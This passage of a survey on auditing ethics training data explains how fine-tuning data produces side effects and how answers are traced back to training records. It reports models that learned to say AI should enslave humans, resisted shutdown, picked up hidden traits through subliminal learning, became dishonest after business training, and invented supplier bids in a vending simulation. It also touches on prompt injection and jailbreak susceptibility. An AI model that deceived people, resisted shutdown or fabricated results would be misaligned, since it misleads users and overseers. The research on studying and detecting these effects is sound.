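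*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured the effect for a method that uses an invented word as the label. A model's misalignment score rose from 0.21 with the default prompt to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine, an idea associated with that word. Telling the model that the label did not apply often still brought out the bad behaviour. If a bias declaration worked the same way, "answer without any vegetarian bias" might make a model's answers more vegetarian.

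Inoculation can also suppress what the developer wants to keep. In one comparison in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the ordinary method reduced leakage of the unwanted trait from 0.89 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, but retention of what the model was supposed to learn fell from 90% to 19%. A method that used an invented word reduced leakage to 0.12 and kept retention at 98.5%. With a different model, the ordinary method didn't reduce leakage at all. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) improved the results by varying the instructions and including some that denied the trait.

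This side effect is hard to avoid with an ethics dataset because the same claims often contain both the bias and the useful content. In the Spanish experiment, the language was easy to distinguish from the capitals. A vegetarian compiler's claims about animals may be sound but biased in what they leave out. A label that stops the model from adopting the bias could also stop it from learning the arguments.

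### One claim in three forms

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on the claim that killing animals is wrong, which Compiler A took from a Jain scripture. The developer could use the bare claim, attribute it to Jains, or add A's bias declaration. Training raises the model's score for the word "wrong" by an amount that depends on how strongly the model already expected it:

push towards "wrong" = 1 − p("wrong" | the text before it)

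The probabilities below are invented to show how this works.

| Training text | Probability of "wrong" before training | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Killing animals is wrong. | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Jains hold that killing animals is wrong. | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A vegetarian chose this claim. Killing animals is wrong. | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Training on the attributed version changes the model least, because the model has already learned what Jains think. The attributed version also only reports a view, so a model can learn the sentence perfectly without becoming more likely to condemn killing animals itself. The declaration adds information about who chose the claim but leaves the claim unchanged.

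None of the experiments compared these three forms, so every prediction in the next table is an inference.

| Finding | Bare claim | "Jains hold that…" | With the bias declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can learn to cite sources | The model has no source to cite | It can name Jains as the source if it has seen the claim in many versions | It can describe the compiler, on the same condition |
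| Naming a website changes a model's answers | There is no label to name | Mentioning Jains brings out the claim | Mentioning a vegetarian brings out the claim |
| Models learn more from labels that were reliable before | No effect | The claim has more influence if other Jain claims fit the rest of the training text | The claim has more influence if A's other claims fit |
| Warnings don't stop models from absorbing plausible claims | The model adopts the claim | It may still adopt the claim if the text argues for it at length | It adopts the claim almost as readily as the bare version |
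| Inoculation keeps a trait from spreading | The model adopts the claim | It mostly links the claim with Jains | It adopts the claim less, but may state it when a prompt mentions vegetarians |

The last two findings give opposite predictions for the bias declaration. Which prediction is right probably depends on whether the model treats the declaration as a comment on the text or as a reason to expect the claim. The developer can get some idea of this before training by checking how much the declaration raises the probability the model gives to "wrong". If the probability hardly changes, the declaration will probably have no more effect than the warnings did. An instruction such as "Answer as a committed vegetarian would" should raise that probability more, and is closer to the instructions that worked.

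The wording of the labels therefore matters as much to an auditor as their content, and a datasheet should state exactly what text the model was trained on. The auditor also has to ask each question in several ways. A model might give a balanced answer to "Is it wrong to kill animals?" but a one-sided answer when the person asking mentions being vegetarian. An auditor who asked only the plain question would miss this, but could use the bias declarations to work out which words to try.

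## Experiments on predicting a model's behaviour from its training data

An auditor who has read every record in a dataset still has to predict what a model will learn from it. A model trained on stories that label theft "wrong" will probably call other thefts wrong, but side effects, which are changes in behaviour outside the subject of the data, are much harder to predict. Most of the evidence on side effects comes from datasets of computer code, bird names, number sequences and everyday questions. Few of the records are moral claims, and none of the datasets gave readers a source or a bias declaration for each record.

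### Insecure code, old bird names and strings of numbers

The best-known side effect is emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that can follow training on insecure code. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

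Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The requested code was as flawed as the code that did have the effect, so the effect seems to depend on what the answers imply about the assistant that gives them. The same could be true of a moral record. A defence of torture written for a student who asked for the strongest argument might teach a model something quite different from the same defence offered as advice, so an auditor has to read the request as well as the claim.

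Other flawed data can do similar damage. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses four small datasets that make models more malicious or more sycophantic (too eager to please): insecure code, bad medical advice, maths mistakes and misaligned opinions. The opinions are the closest of the four to ethics data, and their effect is the least surprising.

Training on harmless data can have side effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 208 bird names from John James Audubon's *The Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. The model then began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it named the electric telegraph when asked about recent inventions.

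One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker in pretraining, and fine-tuning makes it favour the speakers who fit the new data. Each record changes the odds between two possible speakers:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the record from speaker 1 ÷ probability from speaker 2)

Suppose a model initially assigns a nineteenth-century speaker a probability a million times lower than that of a modern speaker who uses old bird names. If the nineteenth-century speaker is twice as likely to produce each record, the two become about equally probable after 20 records, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. These numbers are invented, and researchers still disagree about the explanation, but the calculation shows how weak evidence repeated in every record can outweigh a strong initial expectation.

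Ethics datasets often draw on old texts. A model trained on Bentham and on Victorian translations of scripture might pick up the period's views on subjects that no record mentions, such as the role of women. Nobody has tested this, but listing a source for each record would help. For example, someone who doesn't know birds could easily miss that a dataset's bird names are out of date, but "Audubon, 1838" beside every record would point to the period.

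Betley, Cocola and colleagues also compiled 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each fact is harmless and does not identify Hitler by itself, but a model trained on all of them adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. An auditor who checked a random sample of the records one by one would find nothing wrong.

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that contain no mention of it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of these sequences. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations,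 such as 666. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built from different base models.

A model can acquire a preference for owls from lists of numbers written by another model with that preference, and an auditor could not detect this by reading the lists. Many ethics datasets also contain text written by models, including the verdicts in Aijaz and colleagues' dataset and the moral reflections in Minder and colleagues'. A model trained on verdicts written by a closely related model could inherit traits that have nothing to do with the verdicts. If the dataset records which model wrote each verdict, an auditor can test that model, though the record alone doesn't show what those traits are.

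### How well experts predict side effects

These examples became famous because they surprised people, so they can't show how often an expert reader would be wrong. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues measured this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used AI to create 6,575 small datasets, each of which makes a model trained on it show one of eight behaviours, often with no obvious connection to the data. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

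The researchers recruited 25 people who work or study in machine learning and chose 64 of the datasets, eight for each behaviour. Each participant read nine datasets of about 150 questions and answers. They saw ten records at first and could open the rest. They then chose one behaviour from a list of eight, which included resisting being shut down, speaking as if in the nineteenth century and preferring academic careers to jobs in industry.

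One of the nine datasets was an attention check, with records that openly showed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who got it wrong, which left 21 participants and 168 guesses. Of the 21, 16 were doctoral students or had a doctorate.

Ye and colleagues had planned to accept only the target behaviour, the one they had created each dataset to produce, as a correct answer. After the study, they found that all 64 datasets also produced at least one of the other seven behaviours, so they trained two more models on each dataset and accepted any behaviour that both models showed. This is fairer to readers who spotted a real effect other than the target, but it also makes a lucky guess much more likely.

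| Answers counted as right | Random guessing | 21 participants | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
| The target or any other behaviour the dataset produced | 50% | 63% | 86% |

The participants beat chance by only 8 percentage points under the first rule and 13 under the second. The 95% interval for each difference is about 14 points wide, so their real advantage under the first rule could be anything from about 1 point to 15.

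GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did much better, but one answer supplied a good deal of its score under the second rule. It made three attempts at each dataset, or 192 in all, and named the target in 110 of them. In 64 of the other 82 attempts, it answered that the trained model would resist being shut down. That was true of 43 of the 64 datasets, so 44 of these answers counted as right. Only 12 other answers did:

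(110 + 44 + 12) ÷ 192 ≈ 86%

A person who gave the shutdown answer every time, without reading anything, would have been right about at least 43 of the 64 datasets (67%), more than the participants achieved by reading. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning just made the small model they trained more willing to discuss its own shutdown, where before it had often given disclaimers or stock refusals. The first rule is therefore the better basis for comparing people with the model, and the model's lead there is still large, at 57% to 21%.

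Ye and colleagues graded each dataset's difficulty by asking three AI models to identify the target. Under the second rule, participants scored 24 points above chance on datasets where all three models had succeeded, but only 5 points above chance where all three had failed. One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but a chart caption and an appendix both confirm that accuracy fell as the datasets became more surprising. Participants were also more accurate when they felt more confident, so an auditor who predicts a side effect should state how sure they are.

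Ye and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, since a real auditor wouldn't have a list of eight behaviours to choose from. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to read each dataset in the full collection and name up to four likely effects. Its best guess fully matched the target for 19% of the datasets, partly matched it for 37%, and matched it weakly or not at all for the rest.

### What the low scores can't show

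The participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each guess and opened more than the first ten records only 35% of the time. A professional auditor could spend days on a dataset and might notice patterns the participants missed. But more time might not have helped with the hardest datasets, since the AI models read every record and still failed.

The figure of 63% also isn't an estimate for ordinary training data, because Ye and colleagues selected datasets for their side effects and then chose 64 that covered the whole range of difficulty. The datasets were also artificial and tiny by commercial standards, and many of their effects were weak.

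The side effects seem to come largely from the data rather than from a quirk of one model. Ye and colleagues found the datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then trained five other models on them. For 72% of the datasets, all five models showed the target behaviour more often after training. The effect was less consistent for the most surprising datasets, which the three AI readers had misjudged. All five models showed it for 53% of these, compared with 84% of the datasets the readers had judged correctly.

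The results of training also depend partly on chance. Ye and colleagues later extended the collection to 18 behaviours, applied a stricter test and retrained the small model on 540 of the new datasets. Only 66% of these datasets produced their target behaviour again. Even a skilled reader cannot reliably predict an effect that appears in one training run and not in the next.

An auditor who correctly predicted only the target behaviour would usually have missed other effects. Among the datasets that produced their target again, 96% produced at least one other behaviour, and the average was four. Some of these behaviours were too common to reveal much about a particular dataset, but 84% of the datasets still had an additional effect when the researchers ignored the three most common.

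### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic found a side effect of this kind in Claude Opus 4.7, a model it had already released. Some of the model's training focused on business skills and on dealing with adversarial agents, such as scammers. Anthropic discovered that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for the next version, Opus 4.8. The company reported this in the Opus 4.8 system card, a May 2026 document on the model's abilities and risks.

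Andon Labs tested Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. Opus 4.8 didn't show the misconduct that Opus 4.7 had shown, but it was also less successful, falling for scams more often and negotiating worse deals. The same training had apparently taught Opus 4.7 both the useful skills and the dishonesty, so Anthropic couldn't remove the dishonesty without losing some of the skills.

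The system card gives no figures for how much the business training contributed and doesn't describe the records. The two versions may differ in other ways, so the comparison alone can't prove that the training caused the misconduct. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), suspects that removing the business training did further harm. Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable than its predecessor to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. On one measure, the rate rose from 0.07% to 0.26%. Mowshowitz argues that a model can't learn to handle dishonest people if its training avoids the subject.

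The system card says Anthropic is still working to restore the business skills, which may bring the trouble back. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the later Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 in a Vending-Bench simulation while inventing bids from suppliers. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from this result whether business training was again part of the cause.

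In this case, the data that affected Opus 4.7's honesty were about business. An auditor trying to find out where the model had learned its ethics would have missed them by examining only the ethics datasets, even if those datasets had perfect records.

### Forecasting effects before training

Many effects of training data go in the direction a reader would expect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding text about well-behaved AI reduced models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and adding text about badly behaved AI made models behave worse. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. Leaving a subject out also has fairly predictable results. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, models don't acquire dangerous knowledge that developers have filtered out of their pretraining text.

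Software may be able to predict some of the less obvious effects. Chen, Lee and colleagues define the task in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026). A forecaster receives a description of the model, the fine-tuning dataset and one possible failure, such as deception or sycophancy. It estimates the probability that training on the data would make that failure meaningfully more common. Such a forecast lets a developer reject a dataset without creating a misaligned model.

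Their method performed well above chance. It also beat a model they had trained specially for the task, and a simple forecaster that was given the behaviour of weaker models trained on the same data. Chen and colleagues still think forecasts need to improve before developers can rely on them when choosing data. Someone also has to specify which failure to look for. For an ethics dataset, a declaration of the compilers' biases could help to identify possible failures. If most compilers belong to one church, an auditor could ask for the probability that training will make the model less fair to other religions.

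#### Screening preference data

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a different approach, which looks for unwanted lessons without a list of failures. It applies to preference training, which in its ideal form changes the probability of every answer according to a reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Here ∝ means "in proportion to", and β controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. The reward is a single number, so it combines everything the preferred answers have in common. Suppose people preferred honest answers, and these also happened to be more formal. If honesty and formality each add 1 to the reward and β is 1, an evasive but formal answer and an honest but casual one get the same boost, a factor of about 2.7.

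This kind of confusion can affect moral training directly. Bhalla and colleagues cite research in which models learned to link how moral an answer was with how grammatical it was. A compiler could cause this by writing the good answers more carefully than the bad ones, even without making any dubious moral claims.

To find such confusions, Bhalla and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as formality. They test which features differ between preferred and rejected answers by more than chance would explain. A person then reviews the list and decides which differences the model should learn. If formality shouldn't count, the developer can subtract a formality score from the reward:

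corrected reward = reward − λ × formality score

where λ sets the strength of the correction. In the example above, setting λ to 1 cancels the boost for formality and leaves the boost for honesty.

Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to Dolci, a widely used public collection of preference data intended to improve a model's answers. They found that training on Dolci made a model easier to jailbreak, that is, to trick into breaking its own rules.

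They also planted traits in the data to test ways of correcting them. Altering the examples for 5% of the prompts was enough to make a model with 8 billion parameters overconfident, formal, cheerful or inclined to avoid conflict. Four corrections, including inoculation prompting, substantially reduced most of these traits. Deleting the words that expressed a trait was less reliable than the other three when the trait affected the whole style of an answer. Because the researchers knew which trait they had planted, the test is evidence that the corrections work, but not that the screening would have found an unknown trait.

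*Understanding AI from the Inside* raises a similar concern about early-warning methods in general. In most of the evidence for these methods, researchers already knew the outcome when they looked for a warning sign. The review recommends tests in which researchers commit to a prediction before they know the outcome. It also reports that the order of the training data affects what a model learns, as Minder and colleagues found with their moral reflections.

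### What sources and bias declarations could add

If an ethics dataset had a correct source for every claim and an honest declaration of bias from every compiler, an auditor would know where the claims came from and how the selection might lean. But any side effects of training on the dataset would also depend on the model and the training method. The table treats the datasets and training described above as if their makers had attached such records. Its last two columns are inferences, because nobody has shown such records to readers.

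| Training data | What the record might state | What a reader could then expect | What the reader might still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old bird names | Audubon's book and its date | Old-fashioned names, and perhaps an old-fashioned style | A model that answers as if the telegraph were new |
| Insecure code | That the flaws are deliberate | More insecure code | Hostility towards humans |
| Number sequences | Which model wrote them | Some risk of inheriting that model's traits | Which traits pass on |
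| Business training | That it teaches toughness with adversarial agents | Harder bargaining | How far dishonesty spreads |

The records would probably help most with the bird names and the numbers, because the source contains information that can't be seen in the text. They would help least with the insecure code, where the reader can already see the flaws but would find it hard to foresee that a model will generalise from bad code to contempt for people.

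Auditors of a well-documented ethics dataset might not do as badly as the participants in Ye and colleagues' study. Those participants had no sources or declarations, and the researchers had chosen datasets with surprising effects. Most ethics datasets may have no serious side effects. But a moral claim might reveal more about the speaker's character than a cooking tip does, and so have more influence on a model's general behaviour. The existing experiments don't show which of these considerations matters more.

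Researchers could test whether knowing a dataset's sources and its compilers' declared biases helps auditors predict a model's behaviour. They would fine-tune models on real ethics datasets and ask auditors, some with this information and some without, to predict the results. The auditors would have to write down their predictions before anyone tested the models. They should also predict which behaviours would stay the same, because otherwise an auditor could catch every side effect by predicting all possible ones.

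Besides reading an ethics dataset, an auditor can fine-tune an open model on it and observe what happens, since most of these datasets are small enough. The result is only a guide to what a larger commercial model would do. Ye and colleagues showed that effects found in a small model often appear in larger ones, but they didn't look for effects that appear only in the larger models. Chen and colleagues' forecaster also outperformed one that relied on the behaviour of weaker models.

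A trial of this kind is more informative if every record names its compiler. The auditor can train one model on Compiler A's records and another on an equal number of Compiler B's, then ask both the same questions, including some unrelated to animals. Each model needs several training runs, because a difference that appears only once could be due to chance. If, for example, A's models consistently become more hostile to farmers than B's, the auditor has found a side effect that appears in neither the records nor A's declaration.

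## Methods for tracing a model's answer back to training records

Auditors who can't foresee what a model will learn from a dataset can work backwards from an answer the model has given. If a moral verdict came mainly from a few records, those records' sources and bias declarations would show whose view it reflects. Researchers call this training data attribution, and the two main methods are influence functions and text matching. Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if a record had more weight in training, while text matching searches the training data for passages of the answer. Neither needs a model trained to cite its sources, such as the one Khalifa and colleagues built.

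### How influence functions work

The most direct way to measure a record's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the answers. That takes a separate training run for every record, so influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, define the influence of a record z on an output f as

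influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ stands for the parameters of the trained model.
- f is the output the auditor wants to explain, usually the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer.
- L(z, θ) is the loss, the penalty for predicting record z badly. Its gradient, ∇L, shows how the loss changes as each parameter changes. The minus sign turns this into the direction that improves the prediction.
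- H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss on the whole dataset curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, allows large changes where the other records barely resist them and small changes where they resist strongly.
- ∇f shows how the output responds to each parameter. The symbol ᵀ means that the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and added up.

Adding another copy of a record to a training dataset of N records changes the model's output by about the record's influence divided by N. Removing the record has the opposite effect.

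Suppose a model consists of one number, θ, its rating from 0 to 10 of how wrong it is to eat animals. It learns from three records with the invented ratings 9, 6 and 0. If the loss on a record with rating y is ½(θ − y)², training sets θ to the average rating, 5. The gradient of the loss is θ − y, and H and ∇f are both 1, so the influence of each record is y − 5.

| Record | Rating | Influence | Estimated change if removed | Actual change if removed |
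|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain scripture | 9 | 4 | −1.33 | −2.00 |
| Singer | 6 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| Bentham | 0 | −5 | +1.67 | +2.50 |

The estimates have the right direction and order but are a third too small, because removing one of three records is a big change. With 1,000 records, they would be only 0.1% too small.

For a language model with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, as *Concept Influence* notes, and that training has reached it. In large models, many different parameter settings can fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the result more narrowly, as an estimate of how the model would change if it learned more from the record while staying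 close to its present parameters and predictions.

Repetition causes another problem. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns that influence functions may overlook training sentences that matter only as a group. The Commonsense Norm Bank, for example, contains many reworded versions of the same rules. Removing one version might change nothing because the model can learn the same rule from the others, so each could appear unimportant even if the model depends on the group.

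### Influence in large models

Grosse and colleagues used an approximation of H called EK-FAC to study four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. One answer they traced involves a judgement about values. A user proposes a trade between an AI assistant's "helpfulness module" and "harmlessness module", in which a slightly harmful answer now is exchanged for a slightly unhelpful one later. The assistant rejects the idea and warns of "a race to the bottom".

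For the smallest model, the most influential passage was about parody and misinformation, and had little in common with the answer except the phrase "a race to the bottom". For the largest, it was a discussion of how to design an AI agent's goals so that the agent avoids causing damage. The texts that influenced larger models were generally related to the answer in theme, even when the wording differed. An auditor who searched only for the words of a verdict could therefore miss the most influential records.

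The influence was also spread across many sequences. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the answer. Because the scan covered millions of sequences, that 1% amounts to tens of thousands of texts. An influence of 1 means that another copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by e, or about 2.7. In the eight answers that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, no sequence reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many examples.

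A text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. A record worded "It is wrong to eat animals" might therefore show little influence on how a model completes "Eating animals is…", although a reader would consider the record directly relevant.

These results describe pretrained models. The assistant that gave the answers was larger and had been fine-tuned, so the analysis helps explain where such answers could have come from, but not why the assistant gave them instead of others. This is a serious gap for ethics datasets, which developers often use in fine-tuning.

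### Accuracy and cost of newer methods

Researchers can test an attribution method by training many models on different parts of a dataset and comparing the estimated effects with the real ones. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses results from 100 training runs, each on half of the text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the losses, where 1 means the orders match exactly and 0 means no relation.

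*STRIDE* (2026) applied this kind of test to models with up to 1.38 billion parameters and found its own method more accurate than earlier ones and over ten times as fast as the best of them. A method that compares the words in two texts scored below 0.1 at every model size, so similar wording is a poor guide to which texts changed a model's predictions.

A record with a high influence score may not contain what the auditor is looking for. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models, one on a full collection of text and one on the same collection without a particular fact or grammatical pattern. If only the first model learned the fact or pattern, they checked whether three influence methods could find the texts it had learned from. The texts ranked as influential were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact or pattern. In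 earlier research that they cite, on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

One of their techniques would suit moral questions. For each training text, they subtracted its influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on a nearly identical correct one. An auditor doesn't need to know which moral verdict is correct to use the same subtraction:

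contrast = influence on "Eating animals is wrong" − influence on "Eating animals is permissible"

A recipe or a farming manual might affect both sentences about equally, and its contrast would then be close to zero. A record that pushes the model towards one verdict would have a contrast further from zero.

Methods differ in the time and computing resources they need. EK-FAC takes a lot of time and storage to set up, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) considers this worthwhile only for someone who wants many scores. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) moves most of the computation to an earlier stage, so that tracing an answer takes about as much computation as an ordinary prediction. A demanding set-up could be practical for an auditor with hundreds of moral questions, but not for a user who wants to check one answer.

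If auditors of a small ethics dataset have the original model and the training instructions, they can retrain several times without Compiler A's records and compare the verdicts, so they may not need estimates.

### Matching text word for word

Text matching is simpler and can cover far more data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes all their training data. It works in five steps:

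1. It finds every passage of the answer that also appears word for word in the training data, leaving out any that is part of a longer match or runs past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most unusual passages, up to one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and combines extracts from the same document.
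5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the question and the whole answer.

The tool judges how unusual a passage is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. A passage of four tokens that each make up 1% of the data scores 10⁻⁸. A passage of three tokens, two that each make up 1% and one that makes up a millionth, scores 10⁻¹⁰, so it is more unusual and takes priority even though it is shorter. This step would probably remove a phrase like "it is wrong to" but keep a distinctive line from Bentham.

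The tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in an average of 4.46 seconds, because it uses an index that sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the text that starts there. Its speed is more impressive than the relevance of its results. On a relevance scale from 0 to 3, a language model rated the top document for each answer 1.82 on average, and the top five documents 1.50. That model's ratings had mostly agreed with a human expert's in an earlier round.

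Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the answer or that the answer is true. According to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), merging overlapping passages can also produce a highlight that never appears in full in the training data. An auditor should therefore open the document before attributing all the highlighted text to the document's author.

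Paraphrasing is a more basic limit on tracing. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a program broke long matches into short fragments shared by many documents, so OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. A model that restates Bentham's argument in modern English would probably cause the same problem.

### Tracing moral judgements

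In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran OLMoTrace on more than 26,000 responses in six languages to moral dilemmas, some of which came from ETHICS. Only about 3% of the text matched the training data word for word. The sources of the matching passages varied considerably between languages in cultural origin and training stage. Farid and colleagues conclude that models mostly abstract from their training text, and that similar moral reasoning can develop from quite different material.

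The low overlap is good evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't show which texts shaped the verdicts, because text matching can't detect influence that leaves no shared wording. For an ethics dataset, the tool would be most useful when a model repeats a distinctive sentence from a record, and least useful when it answers only "it's wrong".

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used influence functions to study how OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, learned social reasoning. This skill is close to moral judgement and includes understanding people's feelings and intentions. They found the scores of single documents too noisy to show which parts of the training data mattered, so they added up the scores by topic and format.

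Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that answers to the social reasoning test relied unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. The researchers made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents. Its score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category, which is partial evidence that the influence was real. Matlin and colleagues are extending the method to moral judgement.

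| Study | Method | Models | Training data searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Influence functions | 810 million to 52 billion parameters | At least 10 million sequences in most experiments |
| Liu and colleagues | Text matching | Three OLMo models, up to 32 billion parameters | All 3.2 billion documents |
| Matlin and colleagues | Influence functions | 7 billion parameters | 5.68 million of 1.26 billion documents, or 0.45% |
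| Sindlinger and colleagues | Influence functions | Small and medium GPT-2 models | About 5 million sentences |

#### Verdicts with thousands of sources

A verdict may have no single source to find. Suppose training raises the probability that a model calls stealing "wrong" from 1% to 90%. Influence functions work with logarithms, so the total influence needed is

ln(0.90 ÷ 0.01) = ln 90 ≈ 4.5

If no record contributes more than 0.001, and the contributions add up, the verdict depends on at least 4,500 records. The most influential record supplies only 0.02% of the total, and the model would give almost the same answer without it. Naming that record's author as the source of the verdict would be misleading, and nobody could make much sense of 4,500 separate bias declarations.

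The records can still help if an auditor adds up their influence by compiler, tradition or book. If Compiler A wrote 20% of the records but they account for 60% of the influence on a verdict about meat, A's vegetarianism deserves attention even though no single record does. Errors in the influence scores carry over into these totals, and the scores may miss the effect of repeated records. Much of the influence could also come from pretraining text, whose authors did not declare their biases.

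According to *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, simple methods such as asking a language model to judge the training documents can work when the documents make the behaviour obvious. Tracing the behaviour to particular documents is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset, as when one model picks up unwanted traits from training on another's answers.

### Recording what went into a model

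These methods assume that the auditor knows what the model was trained on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that tests of a finished model can't reliably confirm or rule out training on a particular record. Developers therefore need to create evidence while they train the model.

The simplest evidence is a signed statement. It can identify each file by a digest, a short code calculated from the file's contents, like the one in a nanopublication's web address. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that developers sign a list of a model's training inputs, including the version and digest of each dataset, the training code and the settings. The list also includes the finished model's digest, so nobody can pass the list off as a description of a different model. Before an organisation used the model,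 a program would check these details and then accept the model, block it or set it aside for a person to examine. The short paper describes a plan for testing this but has no results yet.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends a standard for signed file histories to datasets and models. A file's history can list the files it was made from, called ingredients, so the history of a merged ethics dataset could list the exact versions of the datasets it combines.

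Audit trails add the decisions behind the files. In Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, an audit trail is a dated log of events in a model's development, together with who approved them and why. For fine-tuning, it connects each run to a version of the dataset and to the approvals for using it. It also records where human feedback came from. One common way to protect such a log is to calculate each entry's code from the entry and the code before it:

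code of entry n = digest(entry n, code of entry n − 1)

Changing an old log entry changes every later code, so anyone with a copy of the latest code can detect the edit. Ojewale and colleagues provide free software for keeping these logs and describe the extra work for developers as modest.

A trail like this would show when the developer used a dataset and what training followed, both of which matter for ethics data. If it also recorded the alternatives the developer rejected, it would supply some of the reasons Orr finds missing from ordinary documentation. But a signature shows only who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since. A developer could still sign a false list or leave a dataset out of the log.

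### Proving how a model was fine-tuned

Cryptographic proofs reduce the need to trust the developer. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the private data used in it. Akgül and colleagues built a system that lets a developer prove that they produced the released model by fine-tuning a public model on a particular dataset with a declared procedure.

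The developer first commits to the dataset by publishing a code calculated from all its records. In a common design, the Merkle tree, software calculates a digest for each record, combines the digests in pairs, and repeats this until one is left, which serves as the published code. The developer can later show that a record belongs to the dataset by revealing the record and one digest from each level of the tree. For a dataset the size of ETHICS, that takes 18 digests, because a tree with 18 levels can hold 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) records. After the developer commits to the dataset, the system proves each training step and combines the results into one proof.

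Akgül and colleagues tested the method on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by adding a small set of parameters to a model and training only those. Each training step took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds to prove, so proving a run of 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 to 87 hours. The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes and took less than a fifth of a second to check. The simplified arithmetic that makes the proof possible made the model 2–3% worse at predicting text on a standard measure.

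The system can also enforce limits on the data. A developer might prove, without publishing the training examples, that no more than a tenth of them came from one church's texts. The checker would have to trust the labels that identify the church's texts.

These requirements look manageable for an ethics dataset, but the proof covers only fine-tuning from a public starting model. It would not reveal moral material added in pretraining, such as the reflections Minder and colleagues added. It also applies to one exact set of parameters, so someone using a model through a website can't tell from the proof alone whether the company is running that version.

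### Apache Sourcelume

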